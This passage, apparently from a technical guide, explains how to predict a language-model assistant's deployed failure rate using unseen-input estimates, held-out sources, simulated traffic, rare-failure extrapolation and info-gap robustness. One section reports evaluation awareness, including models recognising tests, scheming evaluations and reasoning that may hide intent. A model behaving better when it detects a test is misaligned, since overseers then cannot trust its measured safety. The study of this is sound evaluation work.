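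Small samples are much less reliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) works through a constructed example in which a language model gave 15 answers to the same question about oil producers. The answers had six different meanings, three of which occurred once, so the estimated share of unseen meanings was 3/15, or 20%. The true share was 21%, but one more or one fewer meaning that occurred once would have moved the estimate to 27% or 13%. The paper proposes a correction that pulls fragile estimates towards 50%. For the unseen share, it did about as well as the uncorrected formula on synthetic data and somewhat better on samples of English text.

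Very small shares are hard to estimate even from large samples. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can guarantee a small relative error for every possible mix of kinds. If no kind occurred exactly once in the sample, the estimate would be zero, yet one request in 10,000 could still be of an unseen kind. An error that small hardly matters for a 5% limit but could matter a great deal for a limit on dangerous answers.

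A related formula, due to Good and Toulmin, estimates how many new kinds will appear in the next tn requests:

new kinds ≈ tN₁ − t²N₂ + t³N₃ − …,

where N₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. For the next 100 requests t is 0.1, and the formula gives about two new kinds. It works well up to t = 1 but can become unstable beyond that, because the powers of t grow quickly. A log of 1,000 requests therefore supports a forecast for roughly the next 1,000.

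Collecting more requests reduces the unseen share, though often slowly. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, cites a count of 4.2 billion words from Reddit in which the 10,000 most common words made up nearly 93% of the text and the 100,000 most common made up nearly 99%. Requests about medicines may well have a similarly long tail.

The 2% is a share of traffic, so the testers shouldn't simply add it to the failure rate. If the whole suite is a random sample, its failure rate already accounts for unseen kinds on average, because they had the same chance of selection as any other input. The estimate is more useful for parts of the suite built from kinds the testers have seen, such as extra cases and variations, because those parts contain nothing from the missing 2%. The company can also compare it with the share of unfamiliar traffic its assistant could withstand.

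These estimates don't account for later changes in traffic. Last year's one-off questions can't be used to predict how common photographs, or questions about a new class of medicine, will be next year.

### Withholding a source

Testers can find out how well the suite works for new kinds of input by treating a source they already have as new. They build the suite without it, write down the failure rate they expect on it, and only then run the assistant on its cases. They can do the same with a kind of change, for instance by leaving all misspelled requests out of the suite.

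Suppose the assistant fails on 2.7% of website requests, 3.4% of email requests and 6.1% of requests from a pharmacy's telephone line. The testers withhold each source in turn and predict its failure rate by averaging the rates of the other two.

| Withheld source | Predicted failure rate | Observed failure rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 4.75% | 2.7% | −2.05 |
| Email | 4.4% | 3.4% | −1.0 |
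| Telephone | 3.05% | 6.1% | +3.05 |

The errors from this prediction method always add up to zero, so their average is useless for measuring how well the suite predicts. The largest underestimate is the number to look at. A company that had only the website and email would have expected to meet its 5% requirement on the telephone line, but would have missed it.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this kind of test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, withholding one data set at a time. It reports a gap of 8.4 percentage points for a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B. Seven standard remedies, tried on two models, changed the results on withheld data by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest drop came from removing signals that identify a prompt's data set. This suggests that the classifier also used some of those signals to detect malicious prompts, which would make it hard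 to remove them without weakening detection.

Image recognition researchers have long tested models on changes their developers did not prepare them for, such as blur and other corruption in photographs. For a time, ordinary accuracy seemed like it might predict the results well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar and shifted data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. It found that plotting each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data often produces points close to a straight line. The pattern held across model designs, training set sizes and training times, though it was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for images of tissue.

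A line like this helps testers choose between models, because the model that does better on familiar inputs will probably also do better on shifted ones. But to predict a failure rate, testers need to know where the line lies. They can find that out only by testing several models on judged examples of the particular shift, which they won't have if nobody foresaw it.

The line can also slope downward. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes a set of 1,000 correctly labelled images on which many standard models got worse as they improved on CIFAR-10, a well-known image test. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on the new images fell by about 20%. The researchers built the set to have this property, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur naturally. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies conditions that can produce one.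 If some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the wrong labels, which may help on familiar data and hurt on shifted data.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that do well on one shifted test set are more likely to do well on another. They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At intervals during training, they measured accuracy on familiar data and on seven shifted test sets. They then predicted each shifted score from the familiar score and checked whether a model that beat its prediction on one shifted set also tended to beat it on another.

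Sometimes it did, and sometimes the relationship was negative. The same two test sets could be positively related for one model and negatively for another, with no clear trend by model size. One version of OPT scored 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. The study covers a single task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so larger current models may be more consistent. Still, its results are a good reason for the medicines company to withhold several sources, and to be wary of treating success on the telephone line as evidence about a new country.

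Withholding a source works only if it is new to both the model and the suite, and a language model may have seen the pharmacy's published questions and answers in training. Talwar proves that when a model may have trained on the test cases, evaluators who see only its answers to them can measure its accuracy only if most traffic falls on a small number of distinct inputs. The model could have memorised every test case, so its answers are informative about deployment only if those cases cover most of what users send. Common questions, such as whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with paracetamol, therefore belong in the suite even if the model has already seen them, but for rarer questions the testers need cases it has not seen.

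A withheld source also becomes less useful once the testers have used its results to change the assistant or the suite. After changes based on the telephone results, the assistant will probably do better on the next telephone test than on a source the testers have never tried.

### Predicting failures from unjudged requests

After launch, or during a small trial, the company has real requests but no pharmacist's verdicts on the answers. Yu and colleagues describe methods for estimating the failure rate without those verdicts. The methods use the model's confidence in its answers, the agreement between several models, or the distance between old and new inputs in the model's internal representation.

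A simple version uses confidence scores. Suppose 2.7% of the answers in the suite are failures, and 2.7% have a confidence score below 0.6. If 6% of answers to new requests score below 0.6, the testers predict a 6% failure rate. They assume that confidence and correctness are related in the same way in the new traffic as in the suite.

Every method needs some assumption of this kind. Two versions of next month could have identical requests and identical answers from the assistant, but in one of them a regulator's new warning has made some of those answers wrong, raising the failure rate from 2.7% to 4.6%. A method that uses only requests and answers must predict the same failure rate for both, so it will be off by about one percentage point or more in at least one of them. Without a limit on how the right answers could change, the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

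In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) describe a model that predicts disease partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. If doctors start to order the test for more healthy patients, a patient with the same record is less likely to have the disease. They stress that judging which changes of this sort are plausible requires knowledge of the field.

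Even if the right answer to every question stays the same, the testers need the new requests to resemble ones that pharmacists have already judged. Suppose 95% of new requests are of familiar kinds, for which the testers can justify a predicted failure rate of 3%, and 5% are of kinds they have never seen. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 2.9%, if the assistant gets all the unfamiliar requests right, to 7.9%, if it gets them all wrong. The company's 5% requirement lies inside that range. A method that gives a single number relies on an assumption about the failure rate on unfamiliar requests, and it is least reliable when the assistant is confidently wrong, for instance because it has confused a new class of medicine with an older one. Agreement between models does not rule out such errors if they all learned from the same outdated web pages.

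Testers can sometimes narrow the gap by asking related questions. Talwar shows that for some problems with a known mathematical structure, fresh unjudged inputs are enough if the evaluator can also query the model on further inputs. If a medicine's dose is proportional to body weight, for example, the answer for a child of 20 kg should be twice the answer for a child of 10 kg. If it isn't, at least one answer is wrong, and testers can tell this without a pharmacist. But two consistent answers may both be wrong, and most questions about medicines have no such structure.

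These predictions are probably most useful for deciding which answers pharmacists should look at first. Having pharmacists judge a random sample, even a small one, is a better way to estimate the failure rate. If they found 12 failures in 200 answers, the estimate would be 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%, and it would not depend on any assumption about the assistant's confidence.

### Comparing forecasts with real traffic

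After the company releases one version of its assistant, it can check how well the tests predicted that version's behaviour and use the result to judge its forecast for the next version. One of the most detailed public examples comes from Williams and colleagues, who made their forecasts by replaying ChatGPT conversations with a new model.

A forecast should also be more accurate than simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and simulated conversations came closer to the actual rate than that assumption did for only 11 of them. On the score they had chosen in advance, the simulation was no better overall. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. Forecasts are most valuable when rates change that much, but testers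 can't know beforehand which ones will.

The simulation was also more informative than a set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 comparable cases with a change of at least that size, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. Difficult prompts are good for finding failures, but a model can improve on them without improving on ordinary traffic.

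Williams and colleagues used the same automated judge to score the simulated conversations and the real ones. If the judge misses some kinds of failure, it will miss them in both, so the forecast can match the measured failure rate exactly while both are too low. The medicines company would have the same problem if it used an automated judge. Pharmacists need to check some of the real answers as well as the test answers.

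Recording the forecast before seeing the outcome is also important. Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts before the release of GPT-5.4. They revised them after the release, once they had improved the simulation but before they had looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. A company that kept no record of its original forecast could easily correct only the errors that made its simulation look worse.

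Outside evaluators usually have no access to recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which are now two to three years old. They forecast the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in five OpenAI models, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. But for the six kinds most related to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool use, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Old chats contain few situations where a model could misbehave in these ways.

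An estimate that is right to within a factor of 11 is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that occurs once in 100 answers from one that occurs once in 100,000. It is little help to the medicines company, whose measured rate of 2.7% and limit of 5% differ by less than a factor of two. The company needs recent requests from its own users to make a decision that close.

### Forecasting rare failures

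A failure can be too rare to appear in any test of reasonable size and still be almost certain to happen in use. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. Much rarer failures will usually be absent. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

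A request that produces a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each request in the test set by estimating that chance. They either sample many answers or calculate the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then look at how quickly the highest chances rise as the number of requests grows.

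Let Q(n) be the chance of a harmful answer that only one request in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold, and it fits that factor to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The values of −ln Q are then 6.9 and 4.6, which differ by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continues, the next two values are about 3.1 and 2.0, so the riskiest request in 10,000 has a chance of about 5%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%. The testers could predict this serious problem even if they had seen no harmful answers.

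Risk can also build up when no single request is especially risky. The chance of at least one harmful answer in n requests is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that request i gets a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the settings they tried, the method underestimated that risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a release look safer than it is. The forecasts can also change noticeably with the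 choice of test requests, since they depend on only ten values.

The method assumes that the test requests and the deployed requests come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. In effect, they forecast the results of a much larger test of the same kind. They note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their requests to it, and that users may use a more capable model in new settings. In either case, the riskiest requests in deployment could be of a kind missing from the test set, and a curve fitted to the test requests would then give the wrong forecast.

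### When a model recognises a test

Testing can itself create a distribution shift. If a model can recognise test inputs and behaves differently when it does, its results describe how it behaves in tests rather than in deployment. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests when it recognises a test and on 6% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the test cases and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its measured failure rate is 2.4% and its rate in deployment is 5.8%. It would meet a 5% limit in testing and exceed it in deployment, even if the suite contained exactly the questions that users went on to ask. Adding test cases in the same recognisable format would not correct this underestimate.

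In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. OpenAI has since written that this awareness has already influenced the results of some tests of model behaviour.

Williams and colleagues later gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each one came from a test. It classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In some of the real conversations it misclassified, users were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

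A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one unprompted. In tests for scheming, where a model might deceive people in pursuit of a hidden goal, GPT-5.2's written reasoning explicitly raised the possibility of an evaluation in 26.8% of transcripts. The rate was 1.2% in tests of whether it would cheat on tasks, and 0.018% in real conversations. These figures and the 20.6% come from different models and tests, so they don't form a trend, but they suggest the problem is much worse for tests of a model's conduct than for ordinary questions. This makes sense because recognising a test can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as a medicine's maximum dose, but it could well affect whether the model falsely claims to have checked a source.

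The most promising remedy is to make tests resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.2, the separate copy classified 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. Replaying is harder when a model uses tools, because the testers also have to imitate the tools' responses. In a trial with coding work by OpenAI's own staff, another model compared real and simulated transcripts and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could use the original conversation, the matching version of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only network access, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

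The medicines company could run a similar check by mixing its test cases with logged requests and asking a language model to sort them. If the model did much better than chance, the testers could look for what distinguished the test cases. They may have corrected the spelling, removed greetings or included only questions with clear answers. A result close to chance would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the assistant might detect a difference that the sorting model missed. The assistant's written reasoning might not reveal that it had done so, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent.

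## How wrong the expected inputs can be before the pass fails

The medicines company can estimate how much of last year's traffic its suite missed. It can't estimate how much of next year's traffic will be unfamiliar, but it can calculate how much unfamiliar traffic the assistant could receive before breaking its 5% requirement. This kind of calculation is the core of info-gap analysis, which Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, has developed since the 1990s. An info-gap is the difference between what decision-makers know and what they would need to know to decide well.

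### The three ingredients

An info-gap analysis needs a system model, which describes how the outcome depends on something uncertain, and a requirement that the outcome must meet. It also needs an uncertainty model, which describes how the uncertain quantity might differ from its estimate. *Info-Gap Robustness of a Beam with Uncertain Load* (Ben-Haim, 2024) introduces all three with a beam that rests on a support at each end. Engineers have estimated the load on each metre of the beam, but the real load may differ by an unknown amount.

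The system model is a standard formula for the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the beam at each point. The requirement is that the bending moment not exceed a critical value, M, anywhere along the beam. Under the uncertainty model, the load at each point may differ from the estimate by up to h newtons per metre.

Suppose the estimated load is φ newtons per metre along the whole of a beam of length L. The worst case is then an extra h newtons on every metre. The bending moment is greatest in the middle of the beam, where it equals (φ + h)L²/8. Setting this equal to M and solving for h gives

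h = 8M/L² − φ.

For a 4-metre beam with an estimated load of 1,000 newtons per metre and a critical value of 3,000 newton-metres, h is 500 newtons per metre, so the beam would meet its requirement even if every metre carried 50% more load than the engineers expected. They can calculate this without knowing how likely any particular load is.

For the medicines assistant, the system model is the weighted average of failure rates that gave the 2.7%. The requirement is a failure rate of at most r, here 5%. The uncertainty model can be a contamination model, in which a share h of deployed requests is unfamiliar and the rest follow the reference distribution. If the testers know nothing about the unfamiliar requests, they have to allow for the assistant failing on all of them. With P for the reference distribution and G for the distribution of unfamiliar requests, the set of possible deployment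 distributions is

U(h) = {(1 − h)P + hG, where G can be any distribution}.

### Why there is no largest h

*Uncertainty, Probability and Information-gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2004) gives two axioms for uncertainty models. Contraction requires the set at h = 0 to contain only the estimate, so U(0) = {P}. Nesting requires that the sets never lose members as h grows, so U(h) ⊆ U(h′) whenever h < h′. The contamination model satisfies contraction because there is no unfamiliar traffic at h = 0. It also satisfies nesting because G can be any distribution, including one that contains familiar requests, so a mix with 1% unfamiliar requests also belongs to the 3% set.

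The testers don't know h, and even if they did, they wouldn't know which of the distributions in U(h) their users would produce. Ben-Haim also sets no upper limit on h, because he doubts that past observations can justify one. If all of a quantity's recorded values lie within a range, he treats the range as a summary of what people have seen so far, not as evidence that values outside it are impossible. Even if unfamiliar requests have never exceeded 3% of the company's monthly traffic, they could do so in the first month that users can send photographs.

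A share of traffic can't exceed 100%, but at h = 100% the assistant and any rival could each fail on every request, so comparing their worst cases there would not separate a good assistant from a bad one. Info-gap analysis avoids this problem by starting at the estimate and working outwards, although critics object that this makes it too local when the estimate is poor.

Ben-Haim (1999), in *Set-Models of Information-Gap Uncertainty*, proves that for a broad class of uncertainty models, the probability that the truth lies inside the set can't be calculated from h alone. In this class, which includes the beam's model, n different estimates can be chosen so that the sets of size h around them don't overlap. If probability depended only on h, all n sets would have the same probability. These probabilities can add up to at most 1, so each could be at most 1/n. Because this holds however large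 n is, each would have to be zero. The company therefore needs evidence about its users to support any view of how much unfamiliar traffic is likely.

The company also cannot settle the matter by treating every possible value as equally likely. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty*, shows why with an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. Suppose we know only that a material's density is between 1 and 3 grams per cubic centimetre. If all densities in that range are equally likely, the chance that the density is at least 1.5 is three in four. But the same information means that a gram of the material takes up between a third of a cubic centimetre and a whole one. If all those volumes are equally likely, the chance that the density is at least 1.5 is only one in two. A defender of probabilities could fairly reply that the example discredits only a careless way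 of choosing them, not more considered judgements.

### Calculating robustness

Robustness, written ĥ, is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which even the worst distribution in the set meets the requirement:

ĥ(r) = max {h : the failure rate is at most r for every distribution in U(h)}.

Under the contamination model, the worst case is that the assistant fails on all the unfamiliar requests. This gives the same formula as in Majumdar's proof, with h in place of η:

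worst-case failure rate = (1 − h)p + h = p + h(1 − p).

This rises steadily with h, so the largest acceptable h is the one at which it equals r. Solving for h gives

ĥ(r) = (r − p)/(1 − p)

if r is at least p. With p at 2.7% and r at 5%, robustness is 0.023/0.973, or 2.4%. Of every 1,000 requests, about 24 would be unfamiliar and all of those would fail. The assistant would also fail on about 26 of the other 976, which makes 50 failures in total.

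The 2.4% is slightly more than the 2.3 points from total variation distance because here the unfamiliar requests also replace a few that the assistant would have got wrong anyway.

Robustness of 2.4% means that the assistant is sure to meet the requirement if no more than one request in 42 is unfamiliar. Whether that is enough depends on evidence about traffic, such as the Good–Turing estimate that 2% of last year's requests were of kinds missing from a sample of 1,000. If 2% of next year's requests were new and the assistant failed on all of them, its failure rate would be 4.6%, just within the requirement. However, the gap between 2% and 2.4% is smaller than the estimate's standard error of 0.6 points. If photographs made up 5% of traffic, the unfamiliar share would be more than twice the 2.4% limit.

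The calculation also treats the 2.7% as exact. If the true nominal failure rate were 3.7%, at the top of its 95% interval, robustness would be only about 1.3%.

### The robustness curve

The table gives the assistant's robustness for several requirements, so the company can see what would happen if it promised a figure above or below 5%.

| Requirement, r | Robustness, ĥ | Unfamiliar requests it can withstand |
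|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 0 | None |
| 3% | 0.3% | 1 in 324 |
| 4% | 1.3% | 1 in 75 |
| 5% | 2.4% | 1 in 42 |
| 7.5% | 4.9% | 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 1 in 13 |
| 20% | 17.8% | 1 in 6 |

These points form a straight line when robustness is plotted against the requirement, rising from zero robustness at 2.7%. Other uncertainty models can produce curves, but Ben-Haim identifies two properties that do not depend on the shape.

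One is that robustness is zero at the predicted performance, which he calls zeroing. If the company promised a failure rate of 2.7% because that was the test result, any amount of unfamiliar traffic could make it break the promise. Zero robustness does not mean that the company would certainly break it. Next year's questions might be easier than last year's, and if they were as likely to be easier as harder, the company would have roughly an even chance of keeping its word. But it would have no margin for being wrong about its users. (There is an exception when none of the possible shifts can make the result worse, as with an assistant that always refers unfamiliar requests to a pharmacist.)

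The other property is a trade-off that Ben-Haim calls the pessimist's theorem. A stricter requirement can never have higher robustness. If the assistant's failure rate stays below 4% for every distribution in a set, it also stays below 5%, so tightening the limit from 5% to 4% can rule out values of h but never add any. The company can also read the curve in the other direction, by first choosing how much unfamiliar traffic it wants to be ready for. The lowest failure rate it can guarantee is 7.6% with 5% unfamiliar traffic and 12.4% with 10%.

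The slope of the curve shows how much robustness the company gains by relaxing the requirement. For the assistant, each extra point of robustness raises the failure rate that the company can guarantee by 1 − p, or 0.97 points. If the curve were steeper, the same relaxation would add more robustness.

The cost is so high here because the testers assume that the assistant might fail on every unfamiliar request. If they can show that it fails on at most a share c of them, where c is greater than r, then the worst-case failure rate is (1 − h)p + hc, and robustness becomes

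ĥ(r) = (r − p)/(c − p).

With c at 50%, robustness doubles from 2.4% to 4.9%. If the assistant recognises four-fifths of unfamiliar requests and refers those users to a pharmacist, c is 20% and robustness is 13.3%. Each point of robustness then lowers guaranteed performance by only 0.17 points. If c is no higher than the requirement, the assistant will meet it however much of the traffic is unfamiliar.

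By comparison, cutting the nominal failure rate from 2.7% to 1.7% while leaving c at 100% would raise robustness only to 3.4%. A company with limited time might therefore gain more robustness by training the assistant to recognise questions it can't answer than by improving its answers to familiar ones. But the company would have to justify its value of c for requests nobody has foreseen. Tests on out-of-domain questions support a value only for the kinds of question the testers invented, and the assistant may be worse at recognising others.

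### Meeting the requirement or getting the best score

A developer who optimises picks the assistant with the lowest predicted failure rate. Ben-Haim instead recommends robust-satisficing, which means choosing the option that meets the requirement over the widest horizon of uncertainty. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for seeking a good-enough result. In the lecture *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load*, Ben-Haim (2024) advises engineers to keep a structure's vibration within its limit and maximise robustness, rather than minimise the vibration.

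The two approaches can lead to different decisions. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, considers an animal that can keep feeding where it is or move elsewhere. Suppose it expects to gain 100 units of energy if it stays and 150 if it moves, but moving uses 40. Moving has the better predicted result, 110 units against 100. Now suppose the animal needs 50 units to survive, and its estimates of the food in both places may be too high by the same fraction h. If it stays, it gets 100(1 − h), which is enough until h reaches 50%. If it moves, it gets 150(1 − h) − 40, which is enough only until h reaches 40%, so staying lets it survive a larger error in its estimates.

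The medicines company could face a similar choice if a second version of its assistant had a nominal failure rate of 3.2% but failed on at most half of unfamiliar requests, because it refers people to a pharmacist more often. The second version's robustness at the 5% requirement would be 0.018/0.468, or 3.8%, compared with 2.4% for the original. An optimiser would release the original, while a robust-satisficer would release the second version.

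Ben-Haim argues that a better predicted result is not a good reason to prefer a design, because predicted results have no robustness. But this is true of both designs, so the predictions can still matter to the choice between them. If both versions of the assistant could fail on every unfamiliar request, the one with the lower nominal failure rate would also be more robust at every requirement it could meet. The predicted score is misleading only when a shift could harm one candidate more than the other, and the testers need evidence of that difference before they give up the better score. Robust-satisficing also ignores any chance that things go better than expected, which Ben-Haim measures separately as opportuneness.

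### Building what is known into the uncertainty model

The contamination model is a cautious choice for testers who know almost nothing about the shift. When they know more, as they often do, Ben-Haim recommends the smallest family of sets consistent with what they know. The simplest choice for the beam is a uniform model, in which the load may be wrong by the same amount, h, everywhere.

If engineers know where the errors are likely to be, they can use an envelope model instead. The load at a point x may then be wrong by up to hψ(x), where the envelope ψ is larger at points where they are less sure. In one example from *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020), a hidden load can only be on the left half of the beam, so the envelope is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. In another, turbulence makes the load most uncertain in the middle, so the envelope is a sine curve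 that rises from 0 at the ends to 1 at the centre. If the estimated load has that shape too, robustness is π²/8 times as high as under the uniform model, a gain of 23%.

A fractional-error model is an envelope model in which the possible error is proportional to the estimate. For example, the animal's estimates of its food might all be wrong by the same percentage.

All three forms can describe changes in the assistant's traffic. Suppose the testers are confident that each stratum's failure rate will stay the same and that no new kinds of request will appear, so only each stratum's share of the traffic can change.

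- **Uniform:** Each stratum's share may change by up to h points. In the worst case, routine questions and drug interactions each lose h points, while children's doses and other languages each gain h. The failure rate rises by h(0.20 + 0.10 − 0.04 − 0.01), or 0.25h. The company has 2.3 points to spare, so robustness is 9.2 points.
- **Envelope:** The company is planning to launch in new regions and is mainly unsure about languages. It sets ψ to 1 for languages other than English. For every other stratum, it sets ψ to that stratum's share of the English-language requests. In the worst case, other languages gain h points and everything else shrinks in proportion. The failure rate rises by about 0.177h, so robustness is 13.0 points.
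- **Fractional error:** Each share may change by up to h times its present size. In the worst case, all three of the harder strata grow by that fraction at the expense of routine questions. The failure rate rises by 0.017h, so robustness is 135%.

The shares in the worst case at the limit of robustness show how different these assumptions are.

| Stratum | Reference share | Uniform | Envelope | Fractional error |
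|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 70% | 60.8% | 60.7% | 29.4% |
| Drug interactions | 20% | 10.8% | 17.3% | 47.1% |
| Children's doses | 8% | 17.2% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Languages other than English | 2% | 11.2% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

The failure rate is 5% in each of the last three columns. Under the fractional-error model, a rare group stays fairly rare unless h is very large, so robustness of 135% is less impressive than it sounds beside 9.2 points. If the system launches in a region where a fifth of requests arrive in other languages, that stratum's share is ten times its reference value, an error of 900%. Such a launch looks extremely remote on this scale, even though the company may be planning it for next month.

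Fractional-error models have a worse problem with unanticipated shift. A kind of request that is absent from the reference distribution has a share of zero, and any percentage of zero is zero, so it never enters the set however large h becomes. If the testers add a fifth stratum for photographs, with a reference share of zero and a failure rate of 100%, robustness drops from 9.2 points to 2.0 under the uniform model but stays at 135% under the fractional-error model.

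Ben-Haim calls one uncertainty model more informative than another if its set lies inside the other's at every h. A more informative model can never give lower robustness, because its worst case can't be worse. The envelope model above is more informative than the uniform one, since no stratum's ψ exceeds 1. But testers could also double robustness to 26 points by halving every ψ, without learning anything more about traffic. A robustness figure therefore means little without its envelope, and reporting the worst-case shares as well is usually clearer.

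Extra knowledge raises robustness only if it rules out the worst cases. Ben-Haim (2010) gives a forecasting example with a one-sided model, in which a quantity might drift upwards but not downwards. If the company knew that the share of requests in other languages could only grow, the envelope model's sets would be smaller, but the robustness would still be 13.0 points because growth was already the worst case. Knowing that the share could only shrink would be much more useful because it would rule out growth.

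The company might also know something about how fast the mix of requests can change. Ben-Haim describes slope-bound models, which limit how fast a quantity can move away from its estimate. Suppose requests in other languages start at 2% of traffic and gain at most h points a month, while the other strata keep their relative proportions and total traffic stays level. Over the six months of the company's claim, their average share is then at most 2% plus 3h. The average failure rate reaches the 5% limit when that share is 15.0%, so the assistant meets the limit if growth is no more than 4.3 points a month. At that rate, its failure rate would be 7.3% by the end of August. If the company applied the limit to each month separately, the assistant would meet it only if growth were no more than about 2.4 points a month.

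## Choosing how to measure a shift

The medicines assistant's robustness can be 2.4%, 9.2 points or 135%, depending on the uncertainty model. These figures are not directly comparable because each model measures the size of a shift differently. Even which of two shifts is larger can depend on the measure.

Suppose requests in languages other than English rise from 2% to 14% of traffic, replacing only routine questions. Alternatively, suppose they rise only to 11%, while children's doses rise from 8% to 15% and drug interactions from 20% to 21%. Either change would raise the failure rate to about 5%. The first change is smaller than the second by total variation distance (12 points against 17) but larger by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory (0.166 against 0.137).

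For a reference distribution P and a deployment distribution Q, KL divergence is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)),

where x runs over the possible inputs. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. KL divergence depends on ratios, whereas total variation depends on differences. Growth from 2% to 14% is a sevenfold increase, so it counts for much more than a 12-point rise in routine questions would.

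### The nearest shift that breaks the requirement

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest KL divergence at which its average loss reaches a chosen threshold. The loss can be 1 for a failed answer and 0 for an acceptable one, or it can be a cost in money or time. If ℓ is the loss and r the threshold, stability is

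I(r) = min {D(Q‖P) : E_Q[ℓ] ≥ r},

where E_Q means the average under Q. Nobody could search through every possible Q, but a classical result reduces the problem to finding a single number, λ:

I(r) = max over λ of {λr − log E_P[e^(λℓ)]}.

The nearest failing distribution is an exponential tilt of P. To construct it, testers multiply each outcome's probability by e^(λℓ) and rescale the results to sum to 1. This makes outcomes with larger losses more common, and testers increase λ until the average loss reaches r.

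To see why no other distribution is nearer, let Q* be this tilted distribution and Q any distribution whose average loss is at least r. Then

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖Q*) + λE_Q[ℓ] − log E_P[e^(λℓ)].

D(Q‖Q*) can't be negative, and E_Q[ℓ] is at least r. So D(Q‖P) is at least λr − log E_P[e^(λℓ)], which is the divergence of Q* from P.

Testers don't know P exactly, but they can replace the average under P with the average over their n test results. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator. Computing it requires only a search over λ, which is almost instant.

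For the medicines assistant, 2.7% of losses are 1 and the rest are 0, so E_P[e^(λℓ)] is 0.973 + 0.027e^λ. The failure rate reaches 5% at λ = 0.6401, where stability is 0.6401 × 0.05 − log 1.0242 = 0.0081 nats. This calculation allows any change that makes failures more common.

If the testers are confident that only the mix of the four strata can change, they can use each stratum's failure rate as its loss. The overall failure rate then reaches 5% at λ = 10.17, and stability is 10.17 × 0.05 − log 1.4494, or 0.137 nats, which is 17 times the earlier figure. The table gives each stratum's share of traffic, with its failure rate in brackets.

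| Stratum | Reference | Nearest failure if anything can change | Nearest failure if only the mix can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 70% (1%) | 69.0% (1.9%) | 53% (1%) |
| Drug interactions | 20% (4%) | 20.2% (7.3%) | 21% (4%) |
| Children's doses | 8% (10%) | 8.5% (17.4%) | 15% (10%) |
| Languages other than English | 2% (20%) | 2.3% (32.2%) | 11% (20%) |
| Overall failure rate | 2.7% | 5% | 5% |

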